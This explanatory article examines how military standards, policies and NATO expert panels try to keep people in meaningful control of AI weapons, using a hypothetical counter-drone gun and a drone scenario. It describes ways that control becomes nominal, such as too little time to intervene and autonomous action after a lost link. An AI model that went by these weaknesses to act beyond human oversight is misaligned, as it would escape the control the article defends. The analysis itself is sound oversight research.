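# Human factors guidelines for keeping people in control of military AI

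## What human control means, and what a design guideline is

Human factors guidelines for military AI are written advice to designers on how to keep people in control of weapons, decision aids and intelligence tools that use artificial intelligence. The advice comes from human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines. Armed forces apply it through human systems integration, the part of systems engineering that fits equipment, staffing, training and organisation to the people who will use them. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists the usual reasons for wanting people in control as legal compliance, ethical acceptability, and the safety and efficiency of military operations. It is harder to agree on what counts as control.

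*Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) describes the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, automatic guns from the 1970s that defend ships at close range. Operators set limits for speed and angle of approach and switch the gun on. It then finds, tracks and fires at whatever fits those limits, including friendly targets. Suppose an air base has a similar gun, with AI software to sort the radar tracks. A small, fast object appears, and the software classes it as an enemy drone. The operator's console shows the word HOSTILE, an Accept button, a Stop button and an eight-second countdown. If she presses neither button, the gun fires when the countdown reaches zero. The object could also be one of the base's own drones returning with a dead transponder.

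The operator has only one word of information, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to press Stop. She will therefore let the gun fire nearly every time, and her presence does not change what it hits. An inspector visiting the base would still find a trained person in her seat and a working Stop button.

Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons call this nominal human control. Boardman and McNeish describe it as including a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or to act as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for the human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. Such a person has too little time, understanding or influence to change the outcome. Poor screen design is enough to cause this. An article in Just Security, an online journal of security law, warns that interfaces that hide uncertainty or limit the override make intervention more symbolic than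 substantive.

Much of the common vocabulary nevertheless describes only a person's place in the process. A human "in the loop" takes a direct part in it, a human "on the loop" oversees it, and a human "off the loop" is absent. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) suspects that having a human in or on the loop comforts us because it seems to guarantee that someone is accountable, and thinks the loop model best suits simple, linear systems. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology reports that some writers think meaningful control requires a person to take part in the decision or oversee it. That may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because the operator at the base meets the condition and still decides nothing.

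### Six dimensions of control

NATO set up an exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, to clear up the ambiguity (HFM stands for NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel). The team split control into six dimensions. NATO STO published the final report of a successor group, HFM-330, in December 2025 as *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. The group built on the six dimensions to give a working description of human control as the ability of people to make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, either to bring about a wanted effect or to prevent an unwanted one. Control can be stronger or weaker on each dimension, and the console at the base does badly on most of them.

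Freedom of choice is the degree to which the user can pick from all the courses of action that exist. An operator whose only buttons are Accept and Stop can't hold fire for three more seconds while she calls the tower, or direct the gun to another track first. If her commander questions every Stop but never an Accept, she has even less freedom.

The second dimension is the ability to affect what the system does, either as it acts or in advance through limits on its behaviour. Her influence as it acts depends largely on what Stop does. If Stop cancels one proposal and the software proposes the same track again two seconds later, she has little influence.

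The figure on the screen overstates how long the operator has to decide, even though time sounds like the easiest of the six to measure. If the screen shows eight seconds, a designer has to subtract the time the operator needs to notice the box and find the track, and the time the command takes to reach the gun. When four tracks come up together, the operator has only a quarter of the remaining time for each.

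Understanding the situation means knowing what she needs to about the world outside the software, such as whether a friendly flight is due and what lies behind the target along the line of fire. Understanding the system means knowing its state, where its information comes from, how good that information is, and what its recommendation is based on. For example, the word HOSTILE may be based on speed alone, or on speed and a failed transponder reply, and a good operator would treat those two cases differently.

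The last dimension is predicting how the system will behave in different circumstances and how the environment will affect it. Examples include whether the gun will turn to a second drone flying behind the first, and what will happen to the classifier in heavy rain or when an enemy fills the radar with false returns.

A designer can't improve the six items on the NATO list one at a time, because improving one can worsen another. Three lines of evidence beside the word HOSTILE would help the operator understand the system, but reading them would use up the seconds she needs to act. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) divides the subject differently, under five headings: awareness, weaponeering (roughly, matching weapon to target), context control, predictability and accountability. The NATO list omits accountability, but it includes time, which Kwik's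 headings don't, so it is more useful for designing a console with a countdown.

### Meaningful and effective control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate on autonomous weapons. The phrase means human control that is judged by whether it serves legal and moral ends, such as compliance with the law of war and accountability. Diggelen (2024) treats it as necessary for holding people responsible for decisions on the use of force. When Roff and Moyes (2016) briefed a UN meeting in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, there was no settled answer on what makes control meaningful or how far away the person may be in time or distance. States have still not agreed on a definition. Boardman and McNeish list nine nouns used after "human", including participation, judgment, supervision and agency.

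Boardman and an earlier co-author, Butcher, add a second idea, effective human control, which is human control judged by performance and by the reduction of operational risk. The two ideas usually have the same requirements. A crew that shoots down its own drone, for example, fails to meet either.

They can also conflict, because a strict reading of meaningful control can lead to deaths it is meant to prevent. Schraagen cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's argument that if "meaningful" requires full awareness of the target area and the means to abort an attack quickly, entire classes of precision-guided munitions and close-in defensive weapons would fail the test. Without those weapons, armed forces might kill more civilians. At the base, a rule that the operator must identify every object by camera before the gun may fire would let a salvo of drones through.

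Changes that improve performance can also weaken human control. If a commander who wants more interceptions shortens the countdown to three seconds and assigns four guns to each operator, the system shoots down more drones, but operators have little real chance to use the Stop button.

Schraagen also draws on Missy Cummings, who compares an operator under acute time pressure with the staff who choose and check a Tomahawk cruise missile's target beforehand. No one steers the missile, but its use may comply better with the law of war than the operator's strike. Her argument is persuasive for a building on a well-mapped site. For targets that move or emerge during the fight, Cummings wants the weapon certified through rigorous tests showing that it does better than people would in similar circumstances.

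### Supervisory control, prior control and the ten levels

The operator at the base exercises supervisory control, meaning she monitors a system as it acts and can intervene. Andreas Tsamados and Mariarosaria Taddeo, whose literature review Boardman and McNeish use, found that this is the prominent way of thinking about control of AI in use. According to an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it burdens the human with the dull, time-consuming job of acting as a failsafe. Supervisors also face what Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the better the automation, the less likely a person is to be able to take over when it fails.

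Prior control means that people set limits, before the system acts, on where, when and how it may act. The Montreal article suggests allowing armed land robots on open battlefields and banning them from towns, where they are more likely to meet civilians. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes advance control directives, a kind of contract in which a person authorises future actions for operations that run too fast or too slowly for anyone to direct as they happen. At the base, a commander might restrict the gun to one sector, one altitude band and hours when no friendly aircraft is due.

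Boardman and McNeish name four situations in which prior control may be the only feasible kind. An enemy or the weather may cut communications, there may be too many systems for people to supervise, the information may be too complex for them to take in, or the required response may be too fast. Their example of the last is point defence, which is what the gun at the base does. Eight seconds is close to the limit for supervision, so most of the control over this weapon has to come from whoever sets it up.

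People disagree about whether control beforehand is enough. The philosopher Linda Eggert, who contributed to the same volume as Schraagen, objects that people may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the machine later picks the individual target for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Controlling the programming therefore does not give people control over the choice of target. Schraagen replies that a weapon this unpredictable could not have gone through proper testing, and that commanders would neither trust nor accept it. His reply relies entirely on testing, and he concedes later in the chapter that test conditions often fail to represent the conditions of use.

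An older way to describe such arrangements is by level of automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. The gun at the base is around the sixth level, where the computer acts unless someone vetoes it within a limited time. The exploratory team found such a scale too simple because they saw control as dynamic and having several dimensions. Two consoles can be at the same level even if one gives the operator eight seconds and a display of the sensor evidence, while the other gives two seconds and a red box. Control at a single console can also get worse during a raid, without any change of level, as tracks multiply and the time for each one shrinks. Boardman and McNeish find the same fault in the image of the loop, which is clear but oversimplifies the relationships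 behind it.

The label "autonomous" doesn't show whether a person can control a weapon. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies it to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator, whether or not the operator can override it.

### Terms for the person and the machine

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Transparency is how far a system shows its user its state, reasons, expected results and uncertainty. A designer can make a system more transparent without improving the operator's situation awareness if the operator has no time to read what it shows.

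Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking other evidence. An operator with this bias would accept the label HOSTILE even if the flight schedule open beside her listed a returning drone. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. A classifier that rarely errs in clear weather may err often in a sandstorm, so a well-calibrated operator relies on it less there. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, note that research on trust helps to explain when people rely on automation and comply with it. They add that the older model, in which a person supervises a dependable machine doing a well-defined task, fits less well now that AI is more capable and interactive.

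A decision-support system is software that filters, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. The console is more than a decision-support system because the gun fires when the count runs out, without waiting for Accept.

A learning system is one whose behaviour comes from data. Its makers may freeze it when they field it, retrain it at intervals, or let it change during use. NATO C2COE (2025), the alliance's centre of excellence for command and control, mentions detecting threats in sensor and surveillance data as one use of machine learning. Retraining affects the sixth dimension because an operator who has learned where the system goes wrong may find that it goes wrong elsewhere after retraining. Schraagen expects commanders to refuse any weapon that learns without outside intervention, because nobody could predict its behaviour.

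### Policy, guideline, standard and requirement

Guidance for designers matters because much of how people can control a system is decided before anyone operates it. Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who considers control over a system's design more stringent than control during its use. Someone who relies on control during use may assume that having an operator on the loop is enough, but the operator may not understand why the system behaves as it does.

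Documents that bear on design differ in force. In a policy, an organisation states what it commits itself to. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy for AI-enabled systems is that "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes is essential". An engineer could not work out from that whether the operator's eight seconds are enough. A guideline is advice to designers on a feature or process, for instance "leave the operator enough time to understand the track, and show how much is left", and a designer with a good reason may depart from it.

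A standard is a document that a recognised body agrees and publishes, so that buyers can cite it in contracts. It applies to many products. A standard for consoles might specify where the countdown appears, how large the digits are, and how a tester measures the time between the alert and the last moment at which Stop still works.

A requirement binds one system. Boardman and McNeish define it as a statement of a characteristic or constraint that is unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for the buyer to accept the product. HFM-330 drafted sample requirements from the six dimensions, and the one on time obliges a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand, predict, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with a value, and until it does, the sentence is still a guideline, despite its "SHALL". For the base, it might become: "With up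 to four tracks on screen, the console shall give a trained operator at least eight seconds in which Stop prevents firing." A tester can check whether a console meets that. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) covers the checks that a system meets its specification and its users' needs. A console could meet its specification but not its users' needs if it gives exactly eight seconds and the operator needs fifteen.

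### What a guideline can rest on

A guideline that sets a number needs evidence for it, and some sources of evidence are stronger than others. A standard or policy shows what an institution has adopted and what it requires of contractors, but not whether the advice works. Expert panels can pool experience and address weapons that nobody has fielded yet, but their members may share the same mistaken assumption. Theory can explain why an effect occurs, such as why people are slow to take over after long spells of monitoring. That suggests where to look, but theory seldom gives the size of an effect in seconds.

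Accident inquiries examine real crews working under real stakes. Investigators can show that a chain of events is possible and trace it back through training, staffing and screen layout. But a single accident can't show how often such events happen, and investigators can be tempted to stop at the last person who touched a button. Schraagen compares this to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the way the work was organised. He sees "human error" as a symptom of a system that needs redesign.

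Experimenters, unlike investigators, can give half their operators a display that shows the classifier's uncertainty and the other half one that doesn't, then measure the difference. But the result is established only for those participants and scenarios. Schraagen quotes David Woods on the gap between a demonstration under idealised conditions and real use. Schraagen also quotes Jon Lindsay, who argues that the gap is wide in war because AI depends on large-scale data and stable collective judgments, which war destroys.

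Researchers can also test the guidelines themselves by checking whether people have better control over consoles whose designers followed them than over consoles whose designers didn't. Such a test again depends on its scenarios. Schraagen asks how representative they are and how many are enough, and he rejects any fixed number. The higher the risk, the more scenarios testers need and the more real conditions they have to cover, including edge cases in which the AI is likely to fail. For the gun at the base, that means rain, jamming, four tracks at once, and a friendly drone with a dead transponder.

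## What military standards and policies require of designers

A firm building a console for an air base would have many official documents to consult. The most precise requirements cover how the computer responds to its user, such as how quickly it must respond to a keystroke. The documents on AI leave each project to decide how much human control is enough.

### How far each document binds a designer

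MIL-STD-1472 is the American standard for human engineering, the design of equipment to suit the people who use it. The current revision, H, is the US Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2020), which is 456 pages long. In July 2026, EverySpec, an online library of US military documents, listed no revision newer than H on its page for the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1472E, Department of Defense Design Criteria Standard* (1996).

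Manufacturers have to meet a standard like this when a contract cites it, and even then the parties can trim it. The US Department of Defense's *MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012), the previous revision (G), told government buyers to tailor the standard as part of the contract. If they didn't, the contractor was to work out which parts applied and recommend that tailoring to the government for approval. A requirement worded with "shall" may therefore not be applied to the console. A contractor who finds a display clause expensive has a reason to recommend dropping it, so the buyer needs someone on staff who can see why the clause was there.

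Directive 3000.09 is a policy that applies only to autonomy in weapons. Its three clauses on interfaces require them to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The directive binds the Department's own organisations, so manufacturers must meet whichever of its requirements those organisations write into contracts.

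The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) has a much wider scope, covering software that picks out objects in surveillance images, tools that suggest courses of action, and language models in personnel offices. All the Ministry's staff must apply it from a system's first concept to its disposal. The policy uses "must" for some duties and "should" for others, and a team that can't comply with a rule may tailor it if they assess and manage the added risk. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention, and the riskiest projects may need approval from ministers. The policy applies to suppliers through their contracts.

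Only Part 1 of *JSP 936* has been published. Part 2 is a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, and in late 2025 a resource page on the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's (Dstl's) *JSP 936* training tool still listed it as closed to the public. Outsiders can therefore read what British teams must do, but not the full method those teams use to check that they have done it.

The Ministry directs projects that develop military equipment to an older human factors process called Human Factors Integration. Another policy, JSP 912, makes that process mandatory, and Defence Standard 00-251 accompanies it. According to a footnote in JSP 936, neither document specifically addresses AI. A British team has to apply both and work out for itself what a standard written for ordinary equipment implies for a classifier that nobody can fully explain.

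The remaining documents are advisory. The human factors annex to the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), available on the European Defence Agency's website, is a case study intended to persuade developers to involve more kinds of people in design. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, published its Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide in 2018, with sample requirements for projects to adapt. ISO/IEC TS 8200 is a civilian technical specification on the controllability of AI systems. Neither the guide nor the specification is binding on a weapon project unless a contract cites it. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty that designers would have to obey.

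### What the screen has to show

The European annex includes a story about a drone operator helping to hold a position against armoured personnel carriers. Jamming often cuts the link to her drone, so the new model can track a vehicle and fly the last stretch by itself. Its AI can't tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar equipment and the drone has little processing power. She has to fly it over her own troops to reach the front, and she must be certain that the autonomous mode is off while she does.

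Revision G of the US Department of Defense standard required designers to give users status information about operational modes and availability at all times. Every input also had to produce a consistent, perceptible response. If the system deliberately showed nothing after an invalid input, it had to signal the mistake in another way, such as a different sound. A tester can check all of this in an afternoon by working through a list of modes at the controls.

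Under the clause, the operator at the air base would get a light showing that the gun is in automatic mode and a flash or click when she presses Stop, but no explanation of why the console displays HOSTILE. The clause also allows designers to provide status on request instead of automatically, and an operator with only eight seconds is unlikely to search a menu for it. The current console, with one word and two buttons, could pass with very few changes.

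The UK Ministry of Defence goes further on paper. It says its models should explain their output and give measures of uncertainty that the people concerned can understand, with different views for different people where necessary. An operator would then see an explanation and a measure of uncertainty beside the word HOSTILE. But the ministry says only that models "should" do this, and it doesn't indicate how a team would show that an operator has understood a measure of uncertainty, or how quickly she needs to understand it.

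The Ministry also admits in JSP 936 that it can be difficult or impossible to explain in human terms how a model reached a particular decision. It therefore relies on testing, which lets people estimate the overall risk and judge whether the system is worth using. This is reasonable for a commander deciding whether to switch the gun on. But if tests show that the classifier is right 98 times in 100, the operator still doesn't know whether it is right about the track in front of her.

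The TAID Working Group's proposal comes closest to what an operator would want. In its scenario, the carriers are moving fast and throwing up dust, and the drone operator has to guess whether the AI can cope. The group suggests giving her an estimate of the drone's ability to track and hit the target in those conditions, in a form that doesn't overload or distract her. This would help her judge the AI much better than a mode light would. But the group doesn't say how accurate the estimate has to be, and one that wrongly stayed high in the dust would be worse than none.

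It also lists better situation awareness among the AI's benefits, because live video and a view of the drone's path help the operator anticipate what it will do. Under the drawbacks, it notes that when the link fails she loses that feedback and can't tell why it failed or whether the drone is still heading for the target. The two lists are consistent only if the benefit applies while she is flying the drone herself, because her screen is blank once the AI takes over. In the story, she learns the result from a teammate who is watching the feed from a second aircraft higher up.

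Decision-support systems raise the same problem, but it develops more slowly. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that false but believable output from a language model may lead people into poor decisions. When software advises an operator, teams should identify what other information she has and where it comes from, so they can understand how much the AI influences her. For the console at the base, this would take a few minutes. The only other source is the flight schedule, and if that is on a different screen, the classifier's influence is close to total. Done before anything is built, this quick check would expose a good deal of control that is only nominal.

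When AI supports an important or risky decision, the Ministry also wants a subject matter expert to check the output. This is possible when an intelligence cell has a morning to review a list of suggested targets, but not during a countdown.

### How long the operator has

The American standard sets limits in seconds. Under revision G, real-time systems such as fire control had to respond within the maximum times in a table, and no more slowly than the equipment they replaced. If the computer took more than one second, it had to show a message that it was processing.

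All these figures limit the computer's delay, but the operator's problem is how long she takes to respond. A console that acknowledges her Stop command in a tenth of a second meets the clause whether the countdown is eight seconds or two. The limits help her a little, since a slow computer reduces the time she has left. But a commander could shorten the countdown until no one could use it, and a tester would have no grounds to object under the feedback clause.

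An earlier revision, the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1472F Human Engineering* (1999), included among its general objectives a rule that the workload, accuracy, time constraints, mental processing and communication a design demands "shall not exceed operator capabilities". Someone arguing against a two-second countdown could have cited this rule, but would also have needed a measurement of what operators can do, because the rule doesn't provide one.

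Designers of AI get even less help. Part 1 of JSP 936 has rules on data, bias, security, governance and the environmental impact of computing, but none on how much time a person needs before a decision takes effect. The three interface clauses of Directive 3000.09 don't mention time either. NATO's HFM-330 group left a bracketed placeholder for the number but didn't fill it in.

The TAID story shows why a numerical limit can be hard to set in advance. As the carriers approach, the drone operator has less time to choose between attacking by hand and handing over to the AI. She could wait, hoping for a better signal, but her drone would then be operating closer to her own troops. Waiting has different consequences for her than for the operator at the base, so a single limit would not suit both consoles. This is a reason for each project to set its own limit, but it doesn't justify omitting one.

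### Stopping the machine, and limiting it beforehand

Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for deactivation. For a gun that defends a base against drones, a switch that turns off the whole gun could meet this requirement, but using it during an attack would leave the base undefended while other drones were still coming in. The operator needs a way to cancel a single engagement and keep it cancelled. Designers who take the clause seriously have to decide which functions an operator can deactivate separately, and how fast.

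Civil aviation rules are worded more strongly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* design rules require automated systems to allow a manual override and keep the user in the command role. They also let designers automate a function only if that improves performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness. The gun at the base would fail this last test because it is designed to fire when a person is too slow. So would many ship-defence guns that navies have used for decades, which is Crootof's objection to strict readings of meaningful control.

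When nobody can intervene in time, designers have to rely on controls set in advance. The UK Ministry of Defence requires measures that bound a system's behaviour, such as limits on place, time or function. The ministry says these bounds make the risk easier to quantify. For example, a gun that covers one sector for two hours can make only a limited range of mistakes, and testers can check most of them.

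The Ministry also sets several requirements related to the operational design domain, the conditions for which the makers designed the AI and in which they have shown that it works. Teams must demonstrate that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside that domain. People must monitor the surroundings to check that the system stays within the domain. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, people must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Each agreed context of use must also have an account of where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible, and the team must review that account if the context changes.

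At the air base, these duties would usefully require someone to specify what the gun does when the radar fills with false returns. It could hold fire, which engineers call failing safe, or keep working as well as it can, which they call failing operational. The Ministry tells teams to consider the choice carefully and doesn't prefer either option. That seems right, because if false returns always made the gun hold fire, an enemy would have a reason to create them.

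In the annex's drone example, the operator switches on the autonomous mode, confirms the target, and loses the video when the drone is still several hundred metres from it. From then on nobody can abort the attack. The TAID Working Group concludes that a human in the loop seems impossible in this situation and proposes a "human-before-the-loop approach", with rules of engagement, doctrine and the order of recovery actions settled before the flight. After a lost link, the group says, the drone could abort, continue to the target, hover until the connection returns, or destroy itself.

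In the annex, an anxious operator considers these possibilities while her screen is blank. They would be more useful as a setting. A designer could make her choose one before launch and show her the choice again when she confirms the target, which would give her some control over a part of the flight she can't see. The group does not go as far as recommending this.

The group also claims benefits that its own drone could not deliver. It says a system could be instructed to attack only infrastructure and to hold off when it detects human life, which might reduce collateral damage. But the drone in the story is attacking personnel carriers and can't tell whose they are. A limit that depends on what the machine recognises is only as reliable as that recognition. A limit on where the drone may fly or when its autonomous mode will engage doesn't have that weakness, although it still depends on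 navigation, which jamming can also disrupt.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Before designing the screens, designers must decide which tasks go to the operator and which to the software, a step called function allocation. Revision F of the American standard required the US Department of Defense and its contractors to allocate functions so that the system met its requirements for precision, time, safety and reliability with the fewest people and the least skill possible, at an acceptable cost.

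The aims of effective control include safety and using as few people as possible, and the second works against the operator. A buyer who wants the fewest people will give an operator a second gun to control, then a third. The safety requirement ought to limit this, but it is easier to count the salaries saved than to measure the loss of judgement.

The British approach adds legal and moral aims to the analysis. Under JSP 936, a team must examine how it divides functions between people and AI in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the analysis to produce evidence of compliance with its ethical principles, support safety cases and legal reviews, and ensure that people "remain accountable for, and in control of," what the system does. The team must also work out what part people play in keeping the system safe and free of bias, and how the design helps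 them do so. The console's designers would struggle to show this last point, because the operator is supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes and the design gives her no means of detecting them.

The Ministry requires human-centred design alongside the analysis. Teams must identify the users and understand their characteristics, turn users' needs into requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve users in development and testing, including when software changes. The second of these duties is the most valuable part of JSP 936 for keeping people in control, because it makes the project set numerical criteria that the policy itself doesn't provide. A criterion for how often trained operators must spot a friendly drone, for example, would change the console's design more than any general statement about transparency.

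Designers' obligations depend heavily on who counts as a user. The Ministry's definition covers operators, maintainers, support staff and anyone else who comes into contact with the system or is affected by it. Read literally, that includes the pilot of the returning aircraft and the villagers beyond the perimeter fence. A design team won't invite the villagers to a trial, but it could consider what they need from the console, perhaps a display of what lies behind the target.

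Both European documents rely heavily on training. The Ministry considers it essential that training include unusual cases that stress both the people and the machine and force them to fall back on other ways of working. It also wants users to learn how the system behaves and where it fails, so that they can calibrate their trust. The TAID Working Group adds examples, such as whether a drone tries to find the same vehicle again or looks for another when the AI loses its target.

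These are design questions first, though an operator should also learn the answers in training. If the drone picks a new target by itself, it may pick one of her own side's vehicles, and teaching her about this risk doesn't make it acceptable. Training also can't make up for missing information. The operator at the base could spend a month learning that the classifier confuses returning drones with enemy ones, and on the night she would still have only one word on which to base her decision. The woman in the annex is on only her third flight with the new drone in the field, which is probably closer to how armed forces use new equipment in a war than any training plan is.

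The working group is also concerned about how operators are affected afterwards. If the drone had hit friendly troops, the operator might have felt deeply responsible for the rest of her life, though she had no way to stop it. The group wants the armed forces to share that responsibility, and wants agreement beforehand on what is fair to expect of operators, programmers and the people who buy the equipment. Such support is decent and necessary, but it comes after the design has failed her, and a designer shouldn't treat it as a substitute for a way to abort.

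### What evidence the documents offer

Some of the criteria in MIL-STD-1472 are based on solid measurements. Revision F included data on muscle strength and on how hard men can push and pull for short periods, and it referred designers to a handbook of body measurements of US military personnel. A designer who asks why a handle is a certain size can therefore expect an answer. The feedback clause in revision G, however, cites no study for its one-second threshold, so a designer who wanted to depart from it could not judge the consequences from the clause.

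The FAA does better here because it names a source beside each rule. The rule on keeping the user in command comes from a 1997 work by Billings, which readers can look up. The explanation printed with the rule is an argument rather than a finding: users must be in control because they are responsible for the task and automation sometimes fails. The argument is good, and nearly everyone in the field accepts it, but a designer can't use it to work out how much control is lost when one operator supervises four guns instead of one.

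In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence refers designers to established human factors principles and accepted good practice. It then expects each project team to justify the claims it makes when it tests its own system, for example by showing how fully the tests covered the intended operating conditions. This is sensible, since no central office could know what every console needs, but how well the policy works then depends on the teams and on how thoroughly anyone checks their work.

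The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) gives some idea of how the Ministry is implementing JSP 936. It draws on statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers, senior leaders whom each part of the Ministry nominated after the policy came out. These officers are responsible for ensuring that governance exists, but they do not develop, test or certify systems. The Ministry describes its progress as being at "a formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management, and a minority of its organisations say they don't yet use AI. The report also says that industry and the Ministry's own teams have welcomed the policy's flexibility, though this may be because it leaves the details to them, and none of this evidence shows whether any operator has more control than before.

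The same report explains what the Ministry means by "context appropriate human involvement", its phrase for how people exercise meaningful control. The explanation focuses on the human as the accountable actor, whose legal obligations create the need for human intervention. The nominal control at the air base could satisfy this legal definition. The human factors chapter of JSP 936 is more demanding, and a project that followed only the definition would miss most of that chapter.

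The TAID annex presents an invented scenario, written partly for members of the public who know little about military operations. The ending, in which the drone stops the carrier, is invented too, and none of it is offered as evidence. The annex recommends more work with scenarios. This one is useful for the questions it raises, several of which a designer working from a list of requirements could miss. It can't show how often operators misjudge the dust, or whether an estimate on the screen would help them.

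### Coverage of the six dimensions

The table compares four of these documents against NATO's six dimensions of control. A testable criterion is one a tester could apply to a console without first adding a number or a definition. JSP 936 contains none, because it leaves teams to write their own acceptance criteria. The American standard has one for time, but it covers only the computer's response. The TAID annex describes time pressure at some length but sets no requirement for it, so it counts as silent on time.

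| Dimension | US Department of Defense, MIL-STD-1472G, feedback clause | Directive 3000.09, interface clauses | UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 Part 1 | TAID Working Group, case-study annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| Ability to affect the system | Silence | General aim | General aim | General aim |
| Time to decide | Testable criterion (computer's response only) | Silence | Silence | Silence |
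| Understanding the situation | Silence | Silence | General aim | General aim |
| Understanding the system | Testable criterion (modes, availability, response to input) | General aim | General aim | General aim |
| Predicting behaviour | Silence | Silence | General aim | General aim |

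## Guidance written by expert panels

The official documents set no minimum time for the operator at the air base to decide, and the four in the table include no requirements for her freedom of choice. Designers who want more detailed advice have to turn to specialists, who usually meet, compare what they know and write down what they would do. NATO has done this for the control of AI in three rounds, with an exploratory team, a workshop and a research group that worked for four years.

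Within NATO, this subject belongs to the Human Factors and Medicine panel, one of seven technical panels in the Science and Technology Organization (STO). According to the STO, the panels include national representatives, scientists and engineers, and they set up teams to do particular jobs for a fixed period. The exploratory team that split control into six dimensions also called for human factors guidelines covering every NATO application of AI. Such guidelines would apply to the gun at the base, a program that ranks surveillance photographs overnight, and a planning tool that a headquarters uses for weeks, and no single time limit could suit all three.

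### Advice from the Berlin workshop

At NATO's HFM-322 workshop in Berlin in October 2021, a panel of experts discussed what such guidelines should contain. They preferred augmentation to substitution, meaning that AI should help a person do a task better rather than take it over. The console at the base mostly substitutes, because the software identifies the track and the operator can only agree or object. Software that augments could sort the tracks, mark the one with the failed transponder reply and show the flight schedule beside it, then leave the identification to her. This would take her longer, so it suits an intelligence analyst with a morning to work through a list of buildings better than an operator with eight seconds. In a raid by a dozen drones, the base would probably have to accept some substitution.

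The experts also wanted a "chatty co-pilot" in place of a "silent autopilot". A silent autopilot flies without comment until it meets something it can't handle, then hands over to a pilot who hasn't been following. A good co-pilot mentions the crosswind well before the approach. At the base, most of the benefit would come from the timing. Suppose the radar picks up the small object forty seconds before the gun would fire, but the console shows nothing until the software has classified it. If the console immediately reported something approaching from the north without a transponder reply, the operator could call the tower before the countdown began, gaining half a minute with no change to the countdown itself.

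A talkative machine also takes up attention. Running commentary is welcome when there is one track, but with four it could drown out the one remark that matters. A human co-pilot notices when the captain is busy and stops talking. The console's designers would have to write rules for when the machine should stay quiet, and the phrase "chatty co-pilot" doesn't specify any.

Another recommendation was that the machine should display its confidence. A figure of 60 per cent beside the word HOSTILE would give the operator a reason to hesitate, provided that about 60 in every 100 tracks with that figure are hostile. Even a figure that is accurate on average could mislead her about the returning drone. The base's own drone, with its transponder dead, is as small, fast and silent as an enemy one, so the classifier may show 97 per cent and be wrong. Only evidence from outside the classifier, such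 as the flight schedule, would reveal the mistake.

Crews who guard a base spend most of their time waiting, and the experts advised training during quiet periods. An operator could practise against simulated raids on the console she will use, with an occasional friendly drone among them so that she keeps the habit of checking. But an operator who thinks a real track is part of the exercise may let the gun fire without thinking. To prevent this, the console would need to show unmistakably that it is in training mode and stop the exercise as soon as a real object appeared.

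The panel's most demanding request was a warning when people are losing control. No instrument measures control the way a thermometer measures the heat of a gun barrel, but the console could estimate one part of it. It already counts the open tracks and the time left on each, so it could calculate the seconds available per track and alert the commander when they fall below what trained operators need. The commander could then narrow the gun's sector or bring in a second operator. Loss of understanding is much harder to detect, because an operator who has misread the situation presses the buttons as quickly as one who hasn't.

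### Whether the operator should judge for herself

The experts in Berlin disagreed over whether the human should remain an independent assessor of the evidence or form a single, joint assessment with the machine. Designers can't postpone this choice, because each option requires a different console.

The operator's judgement is most useful when she has evidence the classifier lacks, such as a camera or a call to the tower. Suppose the classifier mislabels one friendly drone in 50, and the operator, judging by herself, would misidentify one in 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, the gun fires at one friendly drone in 500. But if she relies on the label, or on the same radar data that misled the classifier, she will tend to be wrong whenever it is, and the rate rises towards one in 50.

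An independent assessment takes time, though, and a person who repeats the machine's work loses much of the speed the armed forces bought it for. She may also be worse at the task. If the classifier can distinguish two radar returns that look identical to her, her separate opinion will mostly add delay and false alarms. A joint assessment also lets her combine her own information with the software's. For example, she may know that a patrol is late, while the software may have tracked the object since it took off.

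The panel prefers software that talks with the operator often, like a co-pilot, but this makes it hard for the operator to judge independently. An operator who has heard for half a minute that a track is probably an enemy can't assess it with fresh eyes. One compromise is for the software to report facts early, such as the position, the speed and the missing transponder reply, and to withhold its classification until she has formed a view. An intelligence cell could go further and require an analyst to record her own assessment before the recommendation appears. A gun operator doesn't have time for that, so the independent check has to come earlier, from the commander who decides which sector the gun may cover and during which hours.

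### How much of the advice was about AI

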